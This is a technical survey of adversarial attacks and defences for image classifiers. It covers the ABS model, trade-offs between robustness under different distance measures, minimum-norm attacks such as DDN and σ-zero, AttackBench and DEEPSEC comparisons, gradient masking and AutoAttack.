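Schott and colleagues designed ABS to check whether an image contains the features of a digit. For each of the ten digits, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a short list of hidden numbers (eight here). To classify an image, ABS searches for the closest match that each digit's network can generate. It tries 8,000 random settings of the hidden numbers and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. It then chooses the digit with the best match, after applying a small penalty for unusual hidden numbers.

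Both versions classified 99.0% of unaltered digits correctly and did much better than the other models in L0. But neither was robust in all three distances. ABS kept 80% accuracy in L2 but only 8% in L∞, while the binary version kept 77% in L∞ but only 39% in L2. Rounding makes L2 attacks easier because a black pixel only has to rise to 0.5 to count as white. The paper's claim to the best robustness in all three distances is therefore true only of the two versions taken together.

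In sample images, adversarial examples for ABS often look like something between two digits, while those for the Mądry model contain visible but meaningless changes. Schott and colleagues see this as a sign that ABS uses features that people also use, but they report no test with human participants.

The design of ABS also allows an estimate of the smallest L2 perturbation that could possibly work. Suppose an image is at distance r from the closest match for its own digit and at distance d from the closest match for any other digit. A perturbation of size ε can raise r by at most ε and lower d by at most ε. Ignoring the penalty for unusual hidden numbers, the label can't change while r + ε is less than d − ε, which means

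ε < (d − r)/2

If r is 2 and d is 5, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the label.

Across the test set, this lower bound averaged 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for the binary version, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee on a different model. It is an estimate because it assumes the search found the closest match for every digit. It is also far below the median of 2.3 that the attacks found, and too low to prove that ABS is more robust in L2 than the Mądry model, where attacks reached 1.4.

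Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS might have an unfair advantage because an attacker can't compute gradients through it. They tried to compensate with estimated gradients and with an attack designed for ABS called Latent Descent, which moves the image in steps of 1% towards the best match for the most likely wrong digit. But Latent Descent's median L2 distance on ABS was 2.7, while DeepFool with estimated gradients reached 2.4. Latent Descent was therefore not the strongest attack available, and a better one might bring the distance down further.

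The L0 results are even less certain, because they rely only on noise and the pointwise attack. ABS withstood noise on a median of 182.5 pixels, so the pointwise attack had to start from heavily altered images and could easily have stopped with many more changed pixels than it needed to fool the model.

Schott and colleagues released the trained model so that others could test it. In their 2019 review, Wiyatno and colleagues repeat the published results and note that the binary version works only on greyscale images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reuses the ABS figures from the original paper, so it is not an independent check. A preliminary version of ABS for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered images, which gave researchers less reason to pursue it.

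### A trade-off between distances

Schott and colleagues' models were robust in L2 or L∞, but not both. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no classifier can be robust to two types of perturbation at once.

The example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class. Each of the many weak features equals a small number, +η or −η depending on the class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but with 784 of them and η = 0.1, their sum has the same sign as the class 99.7% of the time.

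An L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.2, which makes them all look typical of the other class but hardly changes the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can barely change the sum of the weak ones.

An input with a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1 could belong to class +1, with the weak features altered by an L∞ attack, or to class −1, with the strong feature altered by an L1 attack. The classifier must give the same label in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Its accuracies against the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and on average it does no better than a classifier that always answers +1.

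Real images are far more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that such simple data need not tell us what is inevitable in practice. They therefore also trained MNIST networks on examples from all three distances. One version trained on every example and the other only on the one with the highest loss. The last column counts a digit as correct only if no attack in any distance succeeded:

| Training | L∞, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | All three |
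|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, every example | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, highest loss | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training on all three helped a great deal, but without a trade-off, a single network could in principle have reached 71.8%, the lowest of the three single-distance results.

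Both combined networks learned threshold filters, which account for part of the shortfall. The network trained on the highest loss kept at least 70% accuracy under every gradient-based attack, but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. Training had reduced the loss on its own L1 and L2 examples partly by making stronger adversarial examples hard to find with gradients. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on label-only attacks or using provable defences, both of which would take a lot of computation.

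The trade-off was smaller on CIFAR-10, where they trained against L∞ and L1. The best network kept 61.1% accuracy against both, compared with a possible 66.2%. Accuracy under the pointwise attack alone was 83.4%, far higher than under the gradient-based L1 attacks, so there was no sign of misleading gradients.

Attackers can also mix types of change within one image. An MNIST network trained on both L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one type per image. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker combined a smaller amount of each type.

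### Multi-distance training since then

Later work still aims for high accuracy against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, usually called union accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* builds its training examples step by step, choosing at each step whichever distance raises the loss most. It compares its networks with Tramèr and Boneh's and warns that more random restarts might have lowered the older results. However, Tramèr and Boneh's paper reports 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

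*S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10. It adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-distance method by Jiang and Singh, and tests each distance with AutoAttack. One set of limits is 2/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives an L2 size of only 0.43, so any network that withstands the L2 limit also withstands the L∞ limit, and this set effectively tests only L2 and L1. The other set, 8/255 in L∞, 1.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, tests all three distances.

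*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) still reports lower robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when both training and testing use all three distances. Its experiments are meant to support a theory of how vision transformers learn and use at most 10,000 training images, so they are weak evidence about the best accuracy now possible.

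## How the four compare with newer minimum-norm attacks

Of the four attacks, only DDN is clearly still among the best for the distance it minimizes. In AttackBench, where Cinà and colleagues compared over 100 attack implementations, DDN tied for first among L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and came first on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack nearly matched DDN on some models but fell far behind on others. AttackBench has no results for JSMA or the pointwise attack, so the evidence that newer attacks have overtaken them is less direct.

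### Five newer ways to search

The Brendel-Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary. At each step, it uses the gradient to determine which way the boundary runs, then moves along it towards the original image. In the toy classifier, it could start from the boundary point (0.25, 0.5, 0.4), at an L2 distance of 0.35 from the original. Any move that keeps 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃ unchanged stays on the boundary, and the best such move leads to (0.333, 0.633, 0.333), at a distance of 0.306. The attack stays near the boundary because gradients are most likely to be reliable there.

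The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), begins each step like DeepFool, by finding the point nearest the current image on a flat approximation of the boundary. DeepFool's later steps don't use the original image, so they can drift away from it. FAB also finds the point on the approximate boundary nearest the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two points. Whenever the classifier mislabels the current image, FAB moves part of the way back to the original and continues from there. It works for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

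The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends DDN's changing radius to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms. As *HO-FMN* (2024) explains, FMN alternates between adjusting the size limit ε and updating the perturbation within that limit. It starts with no limit, whereas DDN starts with a radius of 1, and it uses the logit difference as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

FMN applies the limit with a projection suited to each distance, instead of DDN's rescaling. If the current perturbation of the toy image is (−0.35, 0.10, −0.05), an L∞ limit of 0.2 clips it to (−0.20, 0.10, −0.05). An L0 limit of one pixel keeps only the largest change, which gives (−0.35, 0, 0), the one-pixel optimum. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), Pintor, Roli and colleagues report that FMN found smaller perturbations than competing attacks in L0 and L1 but only matched them in L2 and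 L∞.

Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, augmented Lagrangian attacks minimise the sum of a distance and a penalty, but they adjust the penalty's weight during the run. The standard method minimises the sum for one weight, updates the weight and repeats. Rony, Granger and colleagues found this too inefficient for adversarial attacks. Their version, ALMA, from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), updates the weight and the perturbation together at every step and smooths the weight with a moving average. It can also minimise other distances, including CIEDE2000, a measure of how different two colours look to people.

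The fifth attack, σ-zero, is for L0 only. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the number of changed values with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),  with σ = 0.001

An unchanged value adds 0 to the smooth count, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and a change of 0.35 adds 0.99. The L2 optimum in the toy classifier changes all three pixels and has a smooth count of 2.75, while the one-pixel optimum has a count of 0.99. Gradient descent can reduce the smooth count because the count changes gradually with the pixels.

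The attack divides the smooth count by the number of values in the image, so the result is always below 1. It then adds the logit difference, which is zero once the image is misclassified, and another 1 if the image is still classified correctly. Every adversarial example therefore has a lower total than every correctly classified image, and the attack doesn't need Carlini and Wagner's constant c.

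After each step, σ-zero cancels every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, then rises while the image is adversarial and falls otherwise. DDN adjusts its radius similarly, but in the opposite direction. When Cinà and colleagues removed the threshold, the attack changed nearly all of the 3,072 values in a typical CIFAR-10 image. Adjusting the threshold mattered much less. When it was fixed, the median number of changed values stayed at 32 on one model and rose only from 20 to 21 on another, which hardly supports their claim that every component is essential.

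### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench uses the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. It includes five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. One model in each group is undefended, and the others are defended, mostly by some form of adversarial training.

The limit of 2,000 passes per image allows 1,000 steps if each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Once a program reaches the limit, AttackBench returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the program can finish running but can't improve its result. AttackBench also records the closest adversarial example found during the run, because some programs return the last one even if an earlier one was closer. Fixed-budget attacks must split the 2,000 passes among ten values of ε.

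The score, called optimality, compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. The curve ends at ε₀, the size at which the best results of all the attacks combined have reduced accuracy to zero. If ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, an attack that finds nothing leaves an area of ρε₀, and the score is

(ρε₀ − area left by this attack) / (ρε₀ − area left by the best results combined)

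Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and the closest adversarial examples that any attack has found are at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Then ε₀ is 0.6, and the best results leave an area of 0.3, the average of the four distances. An attack that finds examples at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 but fails on the last image leaves an area of 0.375, because a failure counts as 0.6. Its score is (0.6 − 0.375)/(0.6 − 0.3), or 75%.

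If the last image's nearest known example had been at 2.4 instead, the same attack would have scored about 95%. One very robust image can therefore raise all the scores on a model and bring them closer together. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the score penalises attacks less on more robust models. The score is also relative only to the attacks in the benchmark.

### DDN and Carlini-Wagner in L2

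DDN and APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, both had an average score of 92.9% on CIFAR-10. FMN was fifth with 90.8%. On ImageNet, DDN scored 98.6%, just ahead of a version of APGD that tries several target classes (98.1%). Scionis and colleagues note that any misclassification counts in this setting, so the target classes only guide the search.

These are the CIFAR-10 scores for each model, with the Carlini-Wagner results from the best and worst of five libraries:

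| Model | DDN | Carlini-Wagner, best | Carlini-Wagner, worst | Highest score of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 96.0% | 65.3% | 98.9% (ALMA, targeted APGD) |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 60.3% | 44.0% | 88.7% (DDN) |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 98.0% | 95.2% | 44.8% | 98.0% (DDN) |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2% | 79.0% | 58.0% | 95.8% (APGD) |
| Training with generated images | 96.6% | 95.5% | 68.8% | 98.4% (ALMA) |

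A good implementation of Carlini-Wagner is within three points of DDN on three of the five models, despite the limit on passes. Most implementations normally run 10,000 steps for each value of c, and with that many steps the attack might match DDN on more of the models.

ALMA had the highest scores on two models but averaged only 76%, because it scored 62.5% on the confidence-calibrated network and 37.6% on the k-winners-take-all network. The latter keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so its output can jump when a pixel changes slightly. FAB and DeepFool scored about 1% on it, probably because both treat the network as linear. DDN also had its worst result there, 12.6 points behind APGD.

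DDN's tie for first place depends on whether it rounds pixels, as the original attack does. The scores above come from programs that apparently don't round. Adversarial Library, a collection co-written by Rony, has both versions. On the confidence-calibrated model, the version with rounding scored 82.4% instead of 98.0%. Its average over the five models was 88.5%, which would put DDN fifth, behind FMN. That ranking would be unfair if the other attacks don't round.

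The attacks that ranked first in L2 and L0 also share authors with AttackBench. Rony is first author of the DDN paper and joint first author of AttackBench, and three AttackBench researchers also developed σ-zero. But the AttackBench team used each program's default settings with few exceptions and released the code so that others can check the results. Cinà and colleagues kept the same scores in the version of AttackBench they published in 2025.

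AttackBench also suggests that DDN's main ideas have lasted. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size. This is only a correlation, but the σ-zero experiments tested normalisation directly. Removing it raised the number of changed values from 32 to 65 on one model and from 20 to 46 on the other.

### Sparse attacks on the same models

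Among L0 attacks, σ-zero scored highest, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet, followed by FMN with 85.3% and 87.5%. JSMA is on the benchmark's list of attacks, but the results include neither it nor the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. The benchmark covers only attacks that use gradients, so it excludes the pointwise attack.

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with other sparse attacks on 18 models, using 1,000 steps for most attacks. These are the median numbers of changed values for four of the models, with each colour channel counted separately:

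| Attack | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ | CIFAR-10, trained for L1 | ImageNet, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 49 | 90 | 800 | 460 |
| VFGA | 27 | 24 | 51 | 14 |
| FMN | 29 | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 19 | 16 | 34 | 7 |
| σ-zero | 16 | 11 | 32 | 5 |

EAD is designed for L1, which partly explains its high counts, and VFGA adds random noise to selected values. The Brendel-Bethge attack came closest to σ-zero but took 232 seconds per photograph on the ImageNet model, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. The Brendel-Bethge attack's results also depend heavily on its starting point. In the table, it started from images the model already misclassified, but when it had to find its own starting point, it succeeded on only 14.7% of the images for the CIFAR-10 model trained for L∞.

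This may explain why the Brendel-Bethge attack did so badly in AttackBench, where the Foolbox program succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in L2. On the undefended model, the program made no backward passes, so it can't have begun following the boundary. The low score is therefore evidence about how the program finds a starting point rather than how the attack searches.

Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero performed best in 17 of 18 configurations when attacks had a fixed limit on the number of values they could change. But their own results also show the gradient-free attack Sparse-RS slightly ahead on one MNIST network with a limit of 24 pixels, where it fooled the network on 98.9% of digits, compared with 98.1% for σ-zero.

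The gap between gradient-free and gradient-based L0 attacks can be much larger on networks trained against sparse attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tests several of these attacks on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. With an L0 limit of 10, the gradient-free Sparse-RS reduced one network's accuracy to 41.6%, while two versions of the gradient-based Sparse-PGD left it at 56.8% and 58.0%. On a network trained differently, all three left accuracy between 54% and 56%. The tests didn't include σ-zero, so its lead over other gradient-based attacks may not carry over to networks like the first.

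*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes a newer attack that combines gradients with random search. The attack uses the gradient to propose which pixels to change and keeps a change only if it improves the loss. The paper uses σ-zero as one of its main baselines and runs it for 10,000 steps, ten times as many as in σ-zero's original experiments.

None of these comparisons tests σ-zero against JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack or the pointwise attack. The reasons to prefer σ-zero to the two older gradient-based attacks are therefore its lead over other recent attacks and its speed. σ-zero needs one gradient per step and avoids both JSMA's search over pairs of pixels and the repeated L2 attacks that Carlini and Wagner use.

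### One attack, several programs

Carlini-Wagner scores vary widely in AttackBench partly because the programs use their 2,000 passes differently. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, Adversarial Library's program used nearly all of them and scored 96.0%. The TorchAttacks library's program stopped after 201 forward and 201 backward passes and scored 65.3%. The one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes and scored 84.8%. Some programs compute a separate gradient for each of the two logits instead of one gradient for their difference, which doubles the backward passes and leaves fewer steps for the search.

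No library was best throughout. Adversarial Library had the strongest Carlini-Wagner program on two models, CleverHans on two and TorchAttacks on one.

The differences for other attacks were sometimes even larger:

- The original L1 version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while ART's APGD scored 25.6%. ART starts from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbations.
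- On ImageNet in L2, APGD scored 95.9% in Adversarial Library but 36.2% in the original program. The default loss is a rescaled logit difference in the first and cross-entropy in the second.
- FMN scored 97.5% in Adversarial Library but 66.2% in Foolbox on the undefended CIFAR-10 model in L2.

The original Brendel-Bethge program crashed if any image in a batch lacked a misclassified starting point, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashed during the projection.

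Some of the low scores must be wrong. TorchAttacks' L2 version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended model. Its success rate was 5.2%, about the share of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. By definition its score should be zero, but AttackBench lists it as 66.2%. ART's Carlini-Wagner score of 58.0% on the k-winners-take-all model has the same problem, because the program fooled that model on hardly any images it had labelled correctly. These errors make rankings of the weakest programs unreliable. They don't affect DDN's place near the top, because the DDN programs used for its score succeeded on every image.

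### How short runs overstate robustness

An attack that stops too early overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example or finds none at all. For example, DDN's radius rises to 1.05 in the first round and can then shrink by only 5% per round, so after 20 rounds it can't be below 1.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.40. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where typical adversarial examples are about 0.13 away, a 20-round run would find almost nothing closer than 0.40, and robust accuracy at 0.35 would look about as high as accuracy on unaltered images.

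The Carlini-Wagner result depends on the number of search rounds as well as the number of steps. Suppose the search starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 after every failure. On the toy classifier, it fails at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, because c has to be at least 0.133. With three rounds, the attack returns no adversarial example, and the tester counts the image as robust at every distance.

Failures like this also occur on real networks. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack was run on the CIFAR-10 model trained with generated images, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It succeeded on 99.9% of the images using Adversarial Library's program, 72.9% using TorchAttacks' and 61.2% using ART's. Other attacks succeeded on every image, so ART's program was at fault for the remaining 38.8%.

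With a fixed total budget, more search rounds can also make results worse, as ART's five starting points for APGD did. Attacks differ in how many steps they need. When Cinà and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 steps to 100, σ-zero still succeeded on every image, but most competing attacks failed more often.

Programs can also report adversarial examples that aren't valid. The tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* guard against this by running every successful image through the network again. The label must still be wrong, the number of changed pixels must be within the limit, and every value must lie between 0 and 1.

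### Availability and replacements

Carlini-Wagner is the most widely available of the four attacks. AttackBench tested implementations of its L2 version from Foolbox, ART, CleverHans, TorchAttacks and Adversarial Library. It tested DDN from Foolbox and Adversarial Library, and it lists only one library for JSMA. The pointwise attack is available in Foolbox. *Foolbox* (2017) described it as the most effective decision-based L0 attack, but RLGPA has since outperformed it.

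The evidence for the newer gradient-based attacks comes mainly from untargeted tests. AttackBench and the σ-zero experiments ran every attack to cause any wrong label. These comparisons therefore don't cover attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class, for which JSMA and Carlini-Wagner are still useful. They also don't cover transfer to other networks, for which Carlini-Wagner has the confidence margin κ.

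The last column below refers to untargeted attacks, except for RLGPA, which did better than the pointwise attack in both kinds of test.

| Attack | Distance | Information used | Search method | Typical cost | Better attack now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | L0 | Jacobian of the logits or probabilities | Saturates the best-scoring pair of pixels, then scores the rest again | Up to 56 rounds for an MNIST digit; impractical on large photographs | σ-zero, on indirect evidence |
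| Carlini-Wagner | L2, with versions for L0 and L∞ | Gradients of the logits | Minimises size plus a weighted penalty and searches for the weight | About 20,000 to 54,000 gradients per image in L2 | DDN or APGD in L2, APGD in L∞, probably σ-zero in L0 |
| Pointwise | L0 | Predicted label | Restores noisy pixels one at a time | Tens to hundreds of queries for a digit; thousands for a photograph | RLGPA |
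| DDN | L2 | Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | Turns the perturbation and adjusts its length separately | 100 to 1,000 gradients per image | None overall; APGD is level on CIFAR-10 |

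## Why evaluations combine attacks of different families, and where that falls short

Nobody can predict which attack will work best on a new model, so evaluators run several on each image and keep the smallest perturbation found. But an extra attack adds nothing if it fails for the same reason as the others. Some researchers favour a fixed set of varied attacks that anyone can run on any model, while others are convinced only by attacks designed for the defence under test.

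### The smallest perturbation for each image

Suppose two attacks minimise the same distance and find adversarial examples for four images at these distances:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With a limit of 0.5, attack 1 breaks images 1 and 2, and attack 2 breaks images 2 and 3. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, so their average is also 50%. But someone who can run both attacks breaks three of the four images, so the correct figure is 25%. The median adversarial distance falls from 0.4 for either attack alone to 0.3 for the two combined.

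The result depends on the order of the calculation. Choosing the best attack for each image and then averaging over the images gives 25%, while averaging for each attack first and then choosing the lower average gives 50%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends choosing the best attack for each image.

Averaging over attacks also makes a classifier look more robust when a weak attack is added. If a third attack fails on all four images, the average robust accuracy rises to 67%, while the combined figure stays at 25%.

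All the distances have to use the same measure, because an L0 size of 4 is not comparable with an L2 size of 1.4. An evaluator who tests several measures therefore needs a separate minimum for each.

### DEEPSEC's averages and reused examples

DEEPSEC, Ling and colleagues' 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, averaged its results over many attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, argues that this averaging made its conclusions about defences meaningless. On CIFAR-10, the NAT defence ranked best because it had the highest average, but stronger attacks had already shown that NAT was less robust under every distance measure than Mądry and colleagues' training method.

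The averages also mixed distances, weighting L∞ at 50%, L2 at 45% and L0 at 5%. A score of 60% therefore means that an unrealistic attacker, who picks a distance at random with those odds and then a random attack for that distance, would fail 60% of the time.

Ling and colleagues created adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested them on every defended model. They called this a white-box test, but it measures only transfer, and a defence can pass a transfer test without being robust.

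Reusing examples also distorted the comparison between attacks, because DEEPSEC counted only the examples that had fooled the undefended model. Against adversarial training with PGD, the LLC attack appeared to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC, its much stronger iterated version, only 16.3%. But only 134 of the 1,000 LLC examples had fooled the undefended model, compared with all 1,000 ILLC examples, so LLC actually succeeded about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

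Some of the attack programs were also faulty, though the averages would have been misleading even with correct ones. DEEPSEC reported a 76% success rate for JSMA, while the CleverHans program reached 95% with the same setting. In one test, attacks on MNIST succeeded less often with an L∞ limit of 0.6 than with 0.2, although every perturbation within 0.2 is also within 0.6. Carlini examined four attack programs and one defence program and found a significant flaw in each.

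### How defences break gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They distinguish three forms: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A defence shatters gradients when it includes a step with no useful derivative, or when numerical errors make the gradient wrong. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel of the toy image to one decimal place before classifying it. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The image (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) is still an adversarial example, because rounding doesn't alter it.

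The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces the troublesome step with a similar smooth function, but only when computing the gradient. In the toy example, that function can leave the pixels unchanged. The gradient is then (−0.79, 0.40, −0.20) again, and FGSM with ε = 0.2 changes the label to B.

Random gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random each time they run. Suppose a defence flips the toy image left to right half the time, which swaps pixels 1 and 3. The original image has a gap of 1.4 unflipped and 0.8 flipped, so its label is always A. Darkening pixel 1 to 0.25 lowers the unflipped gap to zero but the flipped gap only to 0.45, so the label is B only half the time.

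In a single run, the gradient is largest at either pixel 1 or pixel 3, depending on whether the defence flips the image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs. The average gradient of the gap is (2.5, −2, 2.5), which gives pixels 1 and 3 equal weight. Darkening both to 0.28 produces B with or without the flip.

Random labels can also mislead the pointwise attack. It may restore a pixel to its original value because the image happened to get the wrong label on that query, and end with an image that the classifier usually labels correctly.

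Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a computation many times, for example to clean up an image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the repetitions. If each of 50 repetitions halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and if each doubles the gradient, it grows by the same factor. An attacker can skip the loop with BPDA, or search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, a method Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation.

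Each form of masking therefore stops different attacks:

| Cause of masking | Attacks it tends to stop | Attacks that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| A step without a useful derivative | FGSM, PGD, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner, DDN | Pointwise, Boundary Attack, gradient attacks with BPDA |
| Probabilities that round to 0 or 1 | FGSM, PGD and DDN with cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner, pointwise, Boundary Attack |
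| Randomness | Gradient attacks that use a single run, and label-only attacks | Gradient attacks with EOT |
| A long loop | Gradient attacks that go through the whole loop | BPDA, reparameterisation, and label-only attacks at a high cost per query |

Running the pointwise attack alongside DDN is therefore a good check for a missing derivative, but a defence that uses randomness could stop both. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues name randomness as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail.

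Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros in which the number of ones represents the brightness. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

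The same study lists five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs can reveal a problem, but their absence doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise other researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that it might not cover every case.

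### AutoAttack's four components

The best-known fixed set of attacks is AutoAttack, the ensemble of four that Croce and Hein used to retest the DDN-trained model. Its users choose only the distance and the size limit. Croce and Hein argue that evaluations go wrong mainly because researchers use attacks that are too similar or set them up badly. They found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could produce poor evaluations. A test with no settings to tune removes one source of error and lets researchers compare defences on equal terms.

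Two of the components are versions of APGD, which adapts its step size as it runs. The step starts at twice the size limit. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best image found so far. The search therefore starts wide and gradually narrows.

One APGD version uses cross-entropy and accepts any wrong label. The other aims in turn for each of the nine most likely wrong classes and uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simpler, untargeted form, this loss is

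DLR(x, y) = −(Zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, whereas Carlini and Wagner's logit difference would grow from 2 to 200. A defence therefore can't disturb this loss just by scaling up its logits.

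The third component is FAB, the minimum-norm attack that searches near the decision boundary. It also tries nine target classes. The fourth is Square Attack, which uses random search guided by the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. For eight models, the drop was more than 30 percentage points. The exception's designers had run PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, far more than AutoAttack uses, and AutoAttack's robust accuracy was only 0.03 points above theirs.

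These results are for CIFAR-10 models by Carmon and colleagues (2019), Wang and Zhang (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020), Chan and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). They show robust accuracy under an L∞ limit of about 8/255:

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
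| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Every attack except APGD with DLR fails badly on at least one of these models. On the Pang model, the four results average 31.3%, although the model has no robustness. The two versions of APGD differ by 89 points on that model even though both use gradients, so changing the loss can matter more than changing the attack family.

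The combined result is usually close to the best single attack's result. On 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at exactly 8/255, the difference was less than 0.1 points, and it was never more than 2.2. The ensemble helps mainly because nobody knows beforehand which attack will be best. APGD with DLR was best on most of these CIFAR-10 models, but FAB was best on four. Square Attack was best or tied for best on all nine MNIST models, even though it uses no gradients.

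Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers still use it widely, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. A public ranking needs a standard test like this because a model tested with a weak custom attack could otherwise rank above a more robust model tested with a strong one.

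### The case for adaptive attacks

Carlini and colleagues argue that if a model is claimed to withstand all perturbations up to some size, a single attack within that limit can disprove the claim, even one that nobody has invented yet. Existing attacks have been tuned against existing defences, so a new defence may stop them by accident. In their guidelines, they therefore tell designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences.

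The guidelines also say that the attacks in an evaluation should differ from each other and from the attack used in training. BIM and PGD, for example, are almost the same attack, so running both adds little. Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks should be compared image by image, because even a few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds may indicate masked gradients.

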